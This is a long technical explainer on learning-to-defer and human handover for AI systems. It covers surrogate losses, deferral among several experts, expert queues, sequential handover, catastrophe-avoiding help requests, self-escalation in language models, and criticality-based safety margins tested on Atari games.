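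$$-\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_\perp$$

Minimising it raises the share of the right answer and, on cases that the expert got right, the share of deferral. At the minimum, the shares are

$$q_k = \frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{P(m=y\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)}$$

Both shares have the same denominator, so choosing the largest share reproduces the optimal rule. In case B above, the classifier's best answer gets 0.90/1.99, or 0.452, and deferral gets 0.99/1.99, or 0.497, so the system defers. In case A, the best answer gets 0.438 and deferral gets 0.375, so the system answers.

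A simpler method is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare the two. This is also consistent, but the classifier doesn't learn to specialise. Suppose an expert handles the larger of two groups of patients perfectly, and a linear classifier can fit the smaller group but not both. If the classifier is trained on everyone, it may fit neither group well. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

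Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with separate models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. Joint training was 1.01 percentage points more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training images, its accuracy was 70.12 per cent, compared with 62.33 per cent for separate models.

In a simulation of the problem with two groups, joint training beat separate models by 6.39 points, but only when the loss no longer trained the classifier to fit cases the expert had got right. This change made the surrogate loss inconsistent. The consistent version did no better than separate models. Consistency is a guarantee about training over all possible functions, so it was of little use with linear models, which can represent only some of them.

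### Probabilities greater than 1

The cross-entropy surrogate also gives poor estimates of how often the expert is right. Rearranging the formula for $q_\perp$ gives

$$P(m=y\mid x) = \frac{q_\perp}{1-q_\perp}$$

which exceeds 1 whenever the share of deferral is above one half. Nothing in the training prevents this. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained such a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75 per cent of the time on five classes and 20 per cent on the others. For 39.4 per cent of the test images, the estimated probability that the expert would be right was more than 1.

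The system may still defer correctly, since it only has to find the largest score. The estimates matter if the penalty for asking the expert changes after training, for example because half the staff are off sick. The designer then needs to subtract the new penalty from the expert's probability of being right, and can't use an estimate of 1.3 for that because a probability can't exceed 1.

To remedy this, Verma and Nalisnick proposed a "one-versus-all" surrogate, which treats each score as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The formula $1/(1+e^{-g_\perp})$ converts the deferral score $g_\perp$ into an estimated probability that the expert will be right, which always lies between 0 and 1. This surrogate is also consistent. Its estimates of the expert's accuracy differed from the actual accuracy by 3.01 per cent on average, against 7.58 per cent for the cross-entropy version with its impossible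 values cut to 1. Accuracy was similar or better across their tests, which included hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions.

### Perfect systems that training fails to find

Neither surrogate is reliable when the designer can search only a limited class of functions. Mozannar and colleagues built a simulated task that a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together solve without error. Neither training with the existing surrogates nor comparing separate confidences found a pair that came close to that.

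The cross-entropy formula helps to explain why. When the expert is right, the loss includes both $-\log q_y$ and $-\log q_\perp$. The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so the loss on that case can't fall below $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, and it reaches this minimum only if the shares are equal. The classifier therefore pays a penalty for failing to learn cases that it could safely leave to the expert. Mozannar and colleagues proposed a surrogate that adds the shares before taking the logarithm:

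$$-2\log\big(q_y + \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,q_\perp\big)$$

This surrogate reaches zero whether the system gives the right answer or defers to an expert who does. If the class contains a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, minimising the surrogate provably finds such a pair. This guarantee, called realizable consistency, requires that multiplying any function in the class by a constant gives another function in the class, as is true of linear models and many neural networks. In a noisier simulation, where the best possible error was about 7.5 per cent, the new surrogate had an error of 17.8 per cent, compared with 21.4 per cent for the best earlier method.

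They could not tell whether their surrogate was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, as long as the only penalty for deferring comes from the expert's mistakes. They placed it in a larger family of surrogates, one of which has both kinds of consistency even when there is an added penalty for consulting the expert. They also compared the surrogates on tweets and CIFAR-10 photographs, using recorded human answers.

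| Surrogate | Finds a perfect pair in a limited class? | Tweets: accuracy (%) | Tweets: deferred (%) | Photographs: accuracy (%) | Photographs: deferred (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | No | 91.6 | 55.5 | 96.3 | 35.7 |
| One-versus-all | No | 92.2 | 41.4 | 96.3 | 32.1 |
| 2023 surrogate | Yes | 91.8 | 45.2 | 96.6 | 33.4 |
| 2024 family, generalised cross-entropy | Yes | 92.2 | 42.2 | 96.8 | 23.2 |
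| 2024 family, mean absolute error | Yes | 92.0 | 46.8 | 96.6 | 22.6 |

The accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, often no more than the variation between runs, but the number of requests differs much more. On the photographs, the 2024 surrogates sent over a third fewer cases to people than cross-entropy did, with slightly better results. The loss in this test included no penalty for asking, so none of these systems was trained to save the experts' time.

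### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the optimal rule compares the classifier's best answer with that of the expert most likely to be right. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, let each expert have its own cost, made up of a penalty for mistakes and a fixed fee. A system can then weigh a cheap generalist against an expensive specialist.

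Training is harder, however. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cross-entropy surrogate gives more weight to cases that many experts get right. If six out of eight experts are right, the case counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. Cases that many experts get right tend to be easy ones, where it matters least who decides. One proposed fix credits only the highest-scoring of the correct experts. But training then lowers the scores of the other correct experts, and a specialist who is rarely needed can stop being used.

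Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) found a surrogate loss for several experts that is consistent in both senses. When the only penalty for deferring is for the expert's mistakes, the loss equals 1 minus the total share given to the right answer and to the experts who are right. Montreuil and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts. The resulting systems were 70.3 per cent accurate, but their classifiers were only about 10 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. They point out that this loss corrects the network very little when it starts with a low share on the correct options. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the failure does show that consistency, which describes the minimum of a surrogate, doesn't ensure that training will reach that minimum.

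Their own surrogate uses a softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert. With 32 overlapping simulated experts, it reached 91.9 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent for a classifier that never deferred.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose both which expert to ask and what information to give that expert, with a fee for each. In the Austin school bus case, such a system would have had to decide whether the worker needed more than a yes-or-no question.

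### Experts who are busy, change or get worse

These results assume that cases are drawn independently, so they don't cover tasks in which one decision affects the next. They also assume that the expert is a fixed function and always available. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues leave unavailable experts and experts who change over time to later work.

Some researchers have relaxed the requirements for records of experts' answers. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, built a system that adapts to a new expert from a few sample answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed for training, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) drops the assumption that the pool of experts is fixed.

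The simplest way to protect experts from overload is to cap the share of cases the system may defer. Mozannar and colleagues include such a cap in their exact method. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a limit for each expert, and *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns each agent's strengths while keeping to long-run limits. But a limit on average workload doesn't prevent a sudden rush like the one Waymo's staff faced during the San Francisco power cut.

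Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model the queue itself. A language model answers questions and can pass them to experts, who clear the backlog at a limited rate. With $b$ questions already waiting, the model should defer when its chance of being right is below

$$\tau(b) = 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e}$$

where $M(b)$ is the full cost of adding one more question, including the delay it causes. This is Chow's rule with a price that depends on the queue. Suppose a mistake costs 1, a review costs 0.05, and each waiting question costs 0.02 per round. In each round, the experts have an even chance of finishing one question. For the last question of the day, the threshold is 0.93 if nobody is waiting, 0.73 if five questions are waiting and 0.53 if ten are. A model that is 80 per cent sure should ask in the first situation and answer by itself in the other two.

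The system also has to learn how far to trust the model's confidence, but it gets feedback only on answers that an expert reviews. If early results overstate the model's accuracy, the system will stop sending questions to experts and never get the reviews that would reveal the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until there are enough reviews. In their test on medical questions, accounting for the queue helped only when experts couldn't always finish one question before the next arrived.

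The model includes the queue but assumes that experts are always right, so it leaves out the differences in expert accuracy that motivated learning to defer. It also leaves out the possibility that a long queue makes experts less accurate. In the earlier two-case example, the optimal rule sends half of all cases to the expert. If that workload cut the expert's accuracy on case B from 0.99 to 0.88, the system would score 0.79, slightly worse than the classifier alone. A system that learned the expert's accuracy from records made under a lighter workload would keep deferring.

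Joint training can make such a decline harder to handle. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a classifier that learns to complement an expert may have a high error rate on the cases it leaves to that expert, which would make it a poor substitute when the expert is busy or tired. They suggest adding a term to the loss that makes the classifier learn every case, but this removes the guarantee that training will find a perfect pair.

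## Theory: when to hand over in the middle of a task

The rules for single cases leave out how one decision affects later ones. For example, a doctor who chooses the wrong drug today may have fewer drugs to choose from next month. In the middle of a task, a handover changes the states that come later, and a late handover may leave the person with a situation that nobody can rescue. But an agent that waits a little may find out that it didn't need help.

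### Deferring now or one step later

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, extended learning to defer to treatments that last many steps. At each step, their system compares letting the expert act now with letting the machine act now and deciding again at the next step. It defers when

$$P\big(V_{\text{machine now}}(s) < V_{\text{expert now}}(s) - c\big) > \tau$$

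Both values include the effects of any later deferrals, and $c$ is the cost of the expert's time. The system can't predict exactly how a patient will respond, so it draws many possible models of the patient from past records and calculates both values under each. The probability is the share of models in which the expert's value exceeds the system's by more than $c$. The designer sets the limit $\tau$.

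One test used an artificial task with eight states and 15 steps. The machine loses 5 points in state 6 and earns 1 in every other state. In states 2, 3 and 4, it tends to choose actions that make state 6 more likely. Immediate rewards give no reason to defer in those states, so a short-sighted version of the rule deferred only in state 6, too late to avoid the loss. The full rule deferred in states 2, 3 and 4. Joshi and colleagues also used a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the patient's characteristics gradually changed. The table gives the results after they tuned each version for the best score, without subtracting a penalty for the expert's time.

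| | Artificial task: score | Steps deferred | Diabetes: score | Steps deferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine alone | −1.8 | 0% | 13.2 | 0% |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 100% | 34.2 | 100% |
| Deferral based on the immediate reward | 5.6 | 100% | 36.8 | 41% |
| Deferral based on the whole task | 8.0 | 51% | 36.9 | 40% |

In the artificial task, the short-sighted version could do no better than defer at every step. Looking ahead added almost nothing in the diabetes simulator, where treatment takes effect quickly. Looking ahead mattered more in two tests based on the records of HIV patients, whose virus evolves in response to the drugs. The full rule scored 14.8 and 8.8 in those tests, compared with 9.7 and 4.6 for the short-sighted one. The "expert" in all these tests was a fixed treatment policy, so the results don't show how well a doctor would do after taking over a case halfway through.

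### The cost of switching

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, added a price for the handover itself. If $d_t$ is whoever has control at step $t$, the total cost of a task is

$$\sum_t \big[C_{\text{outcome}}(s_t,a_t) + C_{\text{control}}(d_t) + C_{\text{switch}}(d_{t-1}\to d_t)\big]$$

The total cost includes the cost of what happens, the cost of having a particular person or machine in control, and the cost of switching. Because switching has a cost, the best choice depends on who already has control. Suppose a person would save 1 unit per step over the machine on a difficult stretch of road, and each switch costs 2. Handing control to the person and back costs 4, so it is worthwhile for six steps but not for three. Likewise, a person who is already driving should keep control through a short easy stretch, even if the machine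 would be slightly better there.

The algorithm developed by Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues starts without data on how well the person or the machine drives. It uses optimistic estimates for whatever it has rarely tried and corrects them as it goes. They proved that its regret, the total shortfall compared with the best possible switching rule, grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. On a simulated three-lane road, the algorithm learned to let a machine trained on empty roads drive when there was no traffic, and to switch to a simulated human as traffic increased.

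The proof assumes that people drive as well just after taking over as when they have been driving all along. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false. Their algorithm also learns which driver is better by letting each one drive, even if it crashes, which is acceptable only in a simulation.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster. It can't safely learn which is which by trying them, but it can ask someone who knows.

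Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps safely. Its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, therefore has to approach zero as the task gets longer, and a low average error rate is not enough to ensure this.

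The agent can do this only if what it learns in one state applies to similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume that

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. In words, if the mentor recommended an action in state $s'$, taking it in state $s$ adds a risk no greater than $L$ times the distance between the two states.

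Even this is not always enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments where the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one does not help the agent find it in another. The agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked, and the small risks from these guesses add up.

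The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent then keeps a set of candidate policies, gives more weight to those that match the mentor's past answers, and uses them to propose an action. If the mentor has never recommended that action in a nearby state, the agent asks. Otherwise it acts, but it also asks at random times to check its candidates. The random checks limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking when there is no nearby precedent limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The total extra risk and the share of steps with a request both approach zero.

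Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments where actions have permanent effects. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that wrecks its car at the first step therefore loses by every later step too. Under similar assumptions, the average shortfall per step approaches zero, and the number of requests grows no faster than about

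$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The share of steps with a request thus falls as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. If the constants in the bound are ignored, an agent with one dimension would ask in about 3 per cent of a million steps. With ten dimensions it would ask in 53 per cent, and the task would have to be about 4 million times longer to halve that share. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, although the ones that matter for safety may be fewer.

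Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Giving the agent examples to learn from beforehand could greatly reduce the number of requests. A harder problem is that the agent must measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one candidate detector, which compares the likelihood of a change with that of its reverse, and found that the comparison gave no advantage in detection.

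Other proofs make different assumptions. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty suggests that pursuing reward is risky. When acting for itself, the agent provably won't cause any given simple type of event before a mentor has caused one, but nobody has yet found a version that a computer could run. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and has the agent do nothing when its input is unfamiliar. Its guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of dimensions grows, and doing nothing can be unsafe, for example when the agent is driving a car in traffic.

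### Waiting for more evidence

An agent that is unsure may become surer as it keeps working, so it has to decide whether to hand over now or continue. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) analyses this choice for a small language model that can stop partway through an answer and pass the problem to a stronger model. Shaikh calls this "self-escalation".

Let $b_t$ be the probability, given everything observed up to step $t$, that the small model's finished answer will be right. The stronger model is right with probability $q$. Each further step costs $\kappa$, escalating costs $c_r$ and a wrong answer costs $c_e$. If the only alternative to escalating now is to finish the answer alone, the model should escalate when

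$$b_t < q - \frac{c_r}{c_e} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{c_e}$$

This rule reduces to Chow's rule when the helper is perfect and steps carry no penalty. In Shaikh's simulation, answers have 40 steps, $q$ is 0.9, $c_r$ is 0.15, $c_e$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.002, so the threshold falls from 0.828 at the first step to 0.75 at the last. The small model is right 60 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold, so the rule favours escalating even before the model has learned anything about a particular question.

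But the model can also take one more step and then decide. Escalating now has an expected cost of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Suppose one more step would reveal for certain whether the answer will be right. The model would then finish alone in 60 per cent of cases and escalate in the other 40 per cent. The expected cost, including the remaining steps, would be about 0.15. Waiting therefore lowers the expected cost by 0.10, even though it doesn't change the average chance of success.

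Real evidence is weaker than that, so the best rule has to be worked out backwards from the last step. If $V_t(b)$ is the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards, then

$$V_t(b)=\min\big\{c_r+(1-q)c_e,\;\; \kappa+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(b_{t+1})\mid b_t=b]\big\}$$

The model escalates when the left-hand option has the lower cost. Shaikh proved that this rule always produces a threshold for $b_t$ at each step, assuming that the signals at different steps are independent given whether the answer will be right. In the simulation, the threshold rises only from 0.02 to 0.08 during the answer, then jumps to 0.75 at the end, when no more evidence can arrive. The immediate rule escalated 68 per cent of questions and got 93.4 per cent right. The optimal-stopping rule escalated 40 per cent and got 96.0 per cent right, at a lower cost. The stronger model alone got 90.1 per cent right. It scored lower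 partly because the simulation makes it equally likely to fail on easy and hard questions.

Waiting works well in this simulation because each extra step carries only a small penalty. When Shaikh raised the penalty to 0.02 per step, the best rule was to escalate immediately throughout the first half of the answer, almost regardless of $b_t$. Early deferral also works better in Joshi and colleagues' artificial task, because each step under the machine's control makes a bad state more likely. Waiting is riskier when the delay can't be undone, as when a patient loses a month or a car loses braking distance, than when a half-written answer can be discarded.

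The rule also depends on good estimates of $b_t$. For the immediate threshold, Shaikh proved that the extra cost of using an estimate $\hat b_t$ is at most

$$c_e\,\mathbb{E}\big[|b_t-\hat b_t|\big]$$

In another simulation, Shaikh gave 30 per cent of the failing answers the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, yet the share of questions escalated also fell, from 47 to 37 per cent. He concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The bound doesn't establish this, and in his main simulation the two rules had quite different costs despite using the same accurate probabilities.

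He also tested self-escalation on 257 programming tasks, using one fixed threshold instead of the optimal-stopping rule. The small model solved 62.3 per cent alone and the larger one 80.9 per cent. With escalation partway through, the pair solved 74.7 per cent and generated about as many tokens (pieces of text) as the small model did alone. Deciding only after each answer was complete gave about the same accuracy as escalating partway through, but took 41 per cent more tokens than the small model alone. In these comparisons, tokens from both models count equally. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, so many of the escalations could not have helped.

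A stronger model can read the unfinished work and start almost immediately. A person would need longer, and the situation might change in the meantime.

### Why confidence at each step does not multiply

If an agent is 95 per cent sure of each of ten steps, multiplying gives a 60 per cent chance of success for the whole task. This estimate can be wrong, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin to show why.

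Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and a single coin toss decides both. If both steps succeed on heads, an agent that gives each step a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, because each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two estimates gives 25 per cent, but the task succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the agent is still calibrated at each step and the product is still 25 per cent, but the task never succeeds.

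For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The product is accurate only when the correlation is zero. In the ten-step example, the true chance of success could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent, depending on whether the failures fall in different runs or all in the same ones. When failures cluster, the product is too pessimistic, and a trigger that uses it will hand over to people too often.

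Multiplication does work if each step's probability is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. These conditional probabilities are harder to estimate, because fewer runs reach the later steps without an error. The coin example also assumes that a failed step ruins the task, but an agent that can retry a failed search or reopen the right file may succeed anyway.

A handover is also more valuable when an error would be hard to reverse. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which may not be. Even when two runs are equally likely to fail, only one may need a person before the next step.

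### When the person needs time

In the models above, the helper takes over as soon as the agent asks, or the delay is just another cost. On a road, the car keeps moving while the person gets ready. Let $d$ be the time the person needs before they can affect the outcome. For a task with a reward of 1 for success at the end, the benefit formula becomes

$$B_d(s)=\mathbb{E}_f\big[V_H(S_d)\big]-V_A(s)-c$$

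Here $S_d$ is the state after the delay, and $\mathbb{E}_f$ averages over the states that could arise while a fallback $f$ has control. The fallback could be the agent continuing as before or a simple manoeuvre such as braking. If the task has failed by the end of the delay, $V_H(S_d)$ is zero.

When the agent itself carries on, the delay period is the same with or without a request, so the formula simplifies to

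$$B_d(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[V_H(S_d)-V_A(S_d)\big]-c$$

The benefit of handing over depends on how much better the person would do than the agent, starting from the state when they take over rather than the state when the agent asks.

Suppose a car is 3 seconds from an obstacle. The agent would hit it 90 per cent of the time, and an attentive driver with control now would hit it 10 per cent of the time. A crash counts as a loss of 1, and taking up the driver's attention counts as a loss of 0.02. If the driver could take over immediately, the benefit of requesting a handover would be 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.78. But if the driver needs 5 seconds, the car reaches the obstacle 2 seconds before they can take over. The agent then faces the obstacle alone whether or not it requests a handover, so the benefit of the request is −0.02.

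A different fallback could change the outcome. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops after 4 seconds and 40 metres, 20 metres short of the obstacle. The person then takes over a stationary car and can look for a way round. Here the braking prevents the crash, so a designer shouldn't credit the person with avoiding it. But braking can be dangerous if another car is close behind.

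If braking isn't an option, the car has to request a handover at least 5 seconds before it would reach the obstacle, while it is still 100 metres away. It can't wait for more evidence after that. A trigger that measures only the present danger will fire too late, however accurate it is, so the trigger has to forecast what the agent will face once the person is ready.

Forecasting earlier usually means more false alarms. An agent forecasting 3 seconds ahead can use all the information it had 6 seconds ahead, plus whatever it has observed since, so the best early forecast can't be more accurate than the best late one. In Shaikh's programming test, the AUROC for predicting whether an answer would be right rose from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end.

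Suppose 10 of every 1,000 stretches of road contain an obstacle like this one. A trigger that fires three seconds ahead catches 9 of the 10 and raises 10 false alarms. One that fires six seconds ahead has to raise 99 false alarms to catch the same 9. The early trigger's 108 requests prevent 7.2 crashes on average and do as much harm as 2.16 crashes, a net benefit of about 5 crashes. The late trigger's 19 requests prevent none and do as much harm as 0.38 crashes, even though it scores much better on the usual measures.

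This assumes that the person responds equally well every time. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* warns that false alarms can teach operators to disregard alerts. If the 99 false alarms led the person to respond in time to only a quarter of the real ones, the early trigger would prevent 1.8 crashes, fewer than the 2.16 needed to justify it.

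## Simulated tests of whether the signals are accurate

In a simulator, researchers can save the full state, let the agent continue, then reload it and try something else. By repeating this many times, they can estimate how much a choice mattered or how much an intervention would have helped. The estimate comes from outcomes instead of the agent's own action values, so it can serve as ground truth for judging a trigger's signal.

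Tests that reload a saved moment work only if reloading reproduces the original situation. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) checked this for simulated robot arms by replaying 3,000 saved moments, and every replay matched the original joint movements exactly. A stricter check found that in some runs with artificial sensor noise, the reloaded robot did not receive the same observations as before, so they had to rerun those branches.

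### True criticality and its proxies

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, used saved states to test the value gap. They define the "true criticality" of time step $t$ as the reward an agent can expect to lose if random actions replace its own for $n$ steps:

$$c(t,n;\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

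$R_\gamma$ is the total discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. The altered policy $\pi'(t,n)$ picks actions at random for $n$ steps, then returns to the agent's own policy, $\pi$. If the agent would earn 10 points by following $\pi$, and an average of 7 if its next four actions were random, its true criticality for $n=4$ is 3 points. Criticality is in the same units as the reward, so a user can tell how serious the loss is.

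Grushin and colleagues used random actions rather than the worst action because the agent has to identify the worst action from its own estimates, which may be wrong. An action it rates as terrible could be harmless, and the test would then understate the danger.

They also rejected variance, the basis of several earlier measures. Suppose an agent has 21 actions and chooses the best one in each of two states. In the first state, the best action earns 100 points and the other 20 each lose 100. In the second, the actions earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100. On average, a random action earns about 190 points less than the chosen one in the first state and 100 less in the second. But the variance is 1,814 in the first and 3,667 in the second, so it wrongly ranks the second state as more critical.

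To estimate true criticality, Grushin and colleagues reloaded each saved state at least 10 times, until they were 95 per cent confident that the average loss was within 0.2 of the true average. They followed each trial for 459 steps, because with a discount factor of 0.99 any later reward counts for less than 1 per cent of its value. Collecting the data for two games and two agents took about a week on one computer. An agent at work can't do this before each action, so it needs a quick substitute, which the researchers call "proxy criticality". For one agent they used the gap between the highest and lowest action values. The other agent produces only probabilities, so they used the gap between the highest and lowest log probabilities.

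### Looking up a safety margin

A proxy value of 6 means little to a supervisor, so Grushin and colleagues measured how proxy values relate to true criticality. They took one moment from each of 1,000 games and calculated both its proxy value and its true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They picked half the moments at random and half to cover the full range of proxy values, since high values are rare. For each number of random actions, they then drew a curve showing the loss that 95 per cent of cases should stay below at each proxy value.

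The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this loss stays within a limit the user sets. The numbers below are invented to show how the lookup works.

| Random actions | 95th-percentile loss at proxy value 2 | 95th-percentile loss at proxy value 6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Suppose the user will accept a loss of 1. At a proxy value of 2, taking four random actions keeps the loss within that limit but taking eight does not, so the safety margin is 4. At a proxy value of 6, the margin is 1. If the user will accept a loss of only 0.5, the margins drop to 2 and 0. A designer could have the agent call a person whenever the margin falls below a chosen number. The margin is the number of tolerable mistakes, though, not a forecast of when a failure will happen.

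### What happened in Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested two agents, each named after the algorithm that trained it: APE-X, which estimates action values, and A3C, which produces action probabilities. Both were nearly perfect at Pong, a table tennis game, winning by an average of 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21. They played Beamrider, a shooting game, at an intermediate level.

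The proxy was a noisy predictor of true criticality. In Beamrider, a single random action had very little effect on the A3C agent unless the proxy value was above 5. Even at the highest proxy values, many moments had a true criticality of about zero with four or fewer random actions. In Pong, the A3C agent's true criticality did not rise steadily with the proxy, and the agent seemed to underrate the criticality of moments with proxy values between 4 and 8. For the APE-X agent in Pong, 16 random actions sometimes did more harm than 32. A run of random actions could leave it so disoriented that it lost a second point after regaining control.

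The safety margins allow for this noise by using the 95th percentile and by never letting the curve fall as the proxy rises. Grushin and colleagues drew the curves from part of the data and tested them on 200 other moments. In each of the 24 combinations of game, agent and number of random actions, between 93 and 100 per cent of cases stayed below the curve, and the share was under 95 per cent in only six combinations. The percentiles were therefore about as reliable as intended. But, as with calibration, a flat curve that did not depend on the proxy could pass the same test.

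A more demanding test is whether safety margins shrink before a loss. The table shows the average margin shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed, over 100 games of Beamrider per agent.

| Agent | Accepted loss | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over all steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
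| A3C | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margins were well below average at all three points. The APE-X agent's were close to normal four steps before the loss and fell clearly only in the last two.

In 47 per cent of the A3C agent's losses, the proxy value on the step just before the loss was in the agent's top 5 per cent. For APE-X, the figure was 22 per cent. Chance would give 5 per cent, so the proxy was informative for both agents, but it missed most of their losses. The paper's abstract gives only the higher figure and suggests that supervising 5 per cent of decisions could prevent roughly half of an agent's errors. This is untested because nobody intervened in the experiment, and by the last step it may have been too late to save the ship. A direct test would reload the flagged moments, give control to a better player and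 count how many ships survived.

Supervising 5 per cent of decisions could also be a lot of work. In 100 games of 2,000 steps each, a human would have to watch 10,000 steps. With the A3C proxy, at most 47 of these would be the last step before a loss. Flagged steps may be consecutive, so one request could cover several, but the experiment didn't measure the number of requests.

### Agents whose policy is already wrong

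True criticality measures how much an agent would lose by acting at random instead of following its policy, so it is low when the policy is bad. Suppose an agent is about to take an action that succeeds 15 per cent of the time, and its two alternatives succeed 80 and 10 per cent of the time. A random choice among the three would succeed 35 per cent of the time. The true criticality for one step is therefore 15 − 35 = −20 percentage points, which is lower than the zero it would be in a state where the choice makes no difference. Yet a person who took the best action would raise the chance of success by 65 points.

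Grushin, Woods and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an earlier paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They note that an agent's policy was suboptimal whenever its ship was destroyed. They considered measuring criticality against the best possible policy instead, but finding that policy can be intractable.

They reply that the proxy can still be high when true criticality is low. An agent learns its action values from many similar situations. If it takes a fatal action, it does so because that action worked well in situations that looked alike, where the choice usually did matter. The agent therefore estimates a large gap between the values of its actions even though it has picked the wrong one. The low margins before losses in Beamrider support this.

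The reply works only if the agent has learned that situations of this kind are important. It doesn't help with Huang and colleagues' car, which never learned to value stopping at red lights, or with the agents in Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues' experiments that stopped identifying critical situations while still earning high rewards. The reply also implies that when a bad policy leads to a loss, the proxy is useful because it disagrees with true criticality. A proxy that predicted true criticality perfectly would be low at those moments and wouldn't trigger a call for help. Grushin and colleagues hope that more accurate proxies will improve safety, but greater accuracy under this definition of criticality could make a trigger worse.

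### How much time four steps would give a person

In Atari experiments, one step usually covers four frames of the game. EnvPool, a library for running such games, equates 27,000 steps with 108,000 frames and roughly 30 minutes of play, or about 15 steps per second. Grushin and colleagues don't report how many frames their steps covered, but they used RLlib, a library that applies the standard DeepMind settings for Atari by default, according to Ray's *RLlib Models and Preprocessors*. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, which prepares the games in a similar way, also defaults to four frames per step.

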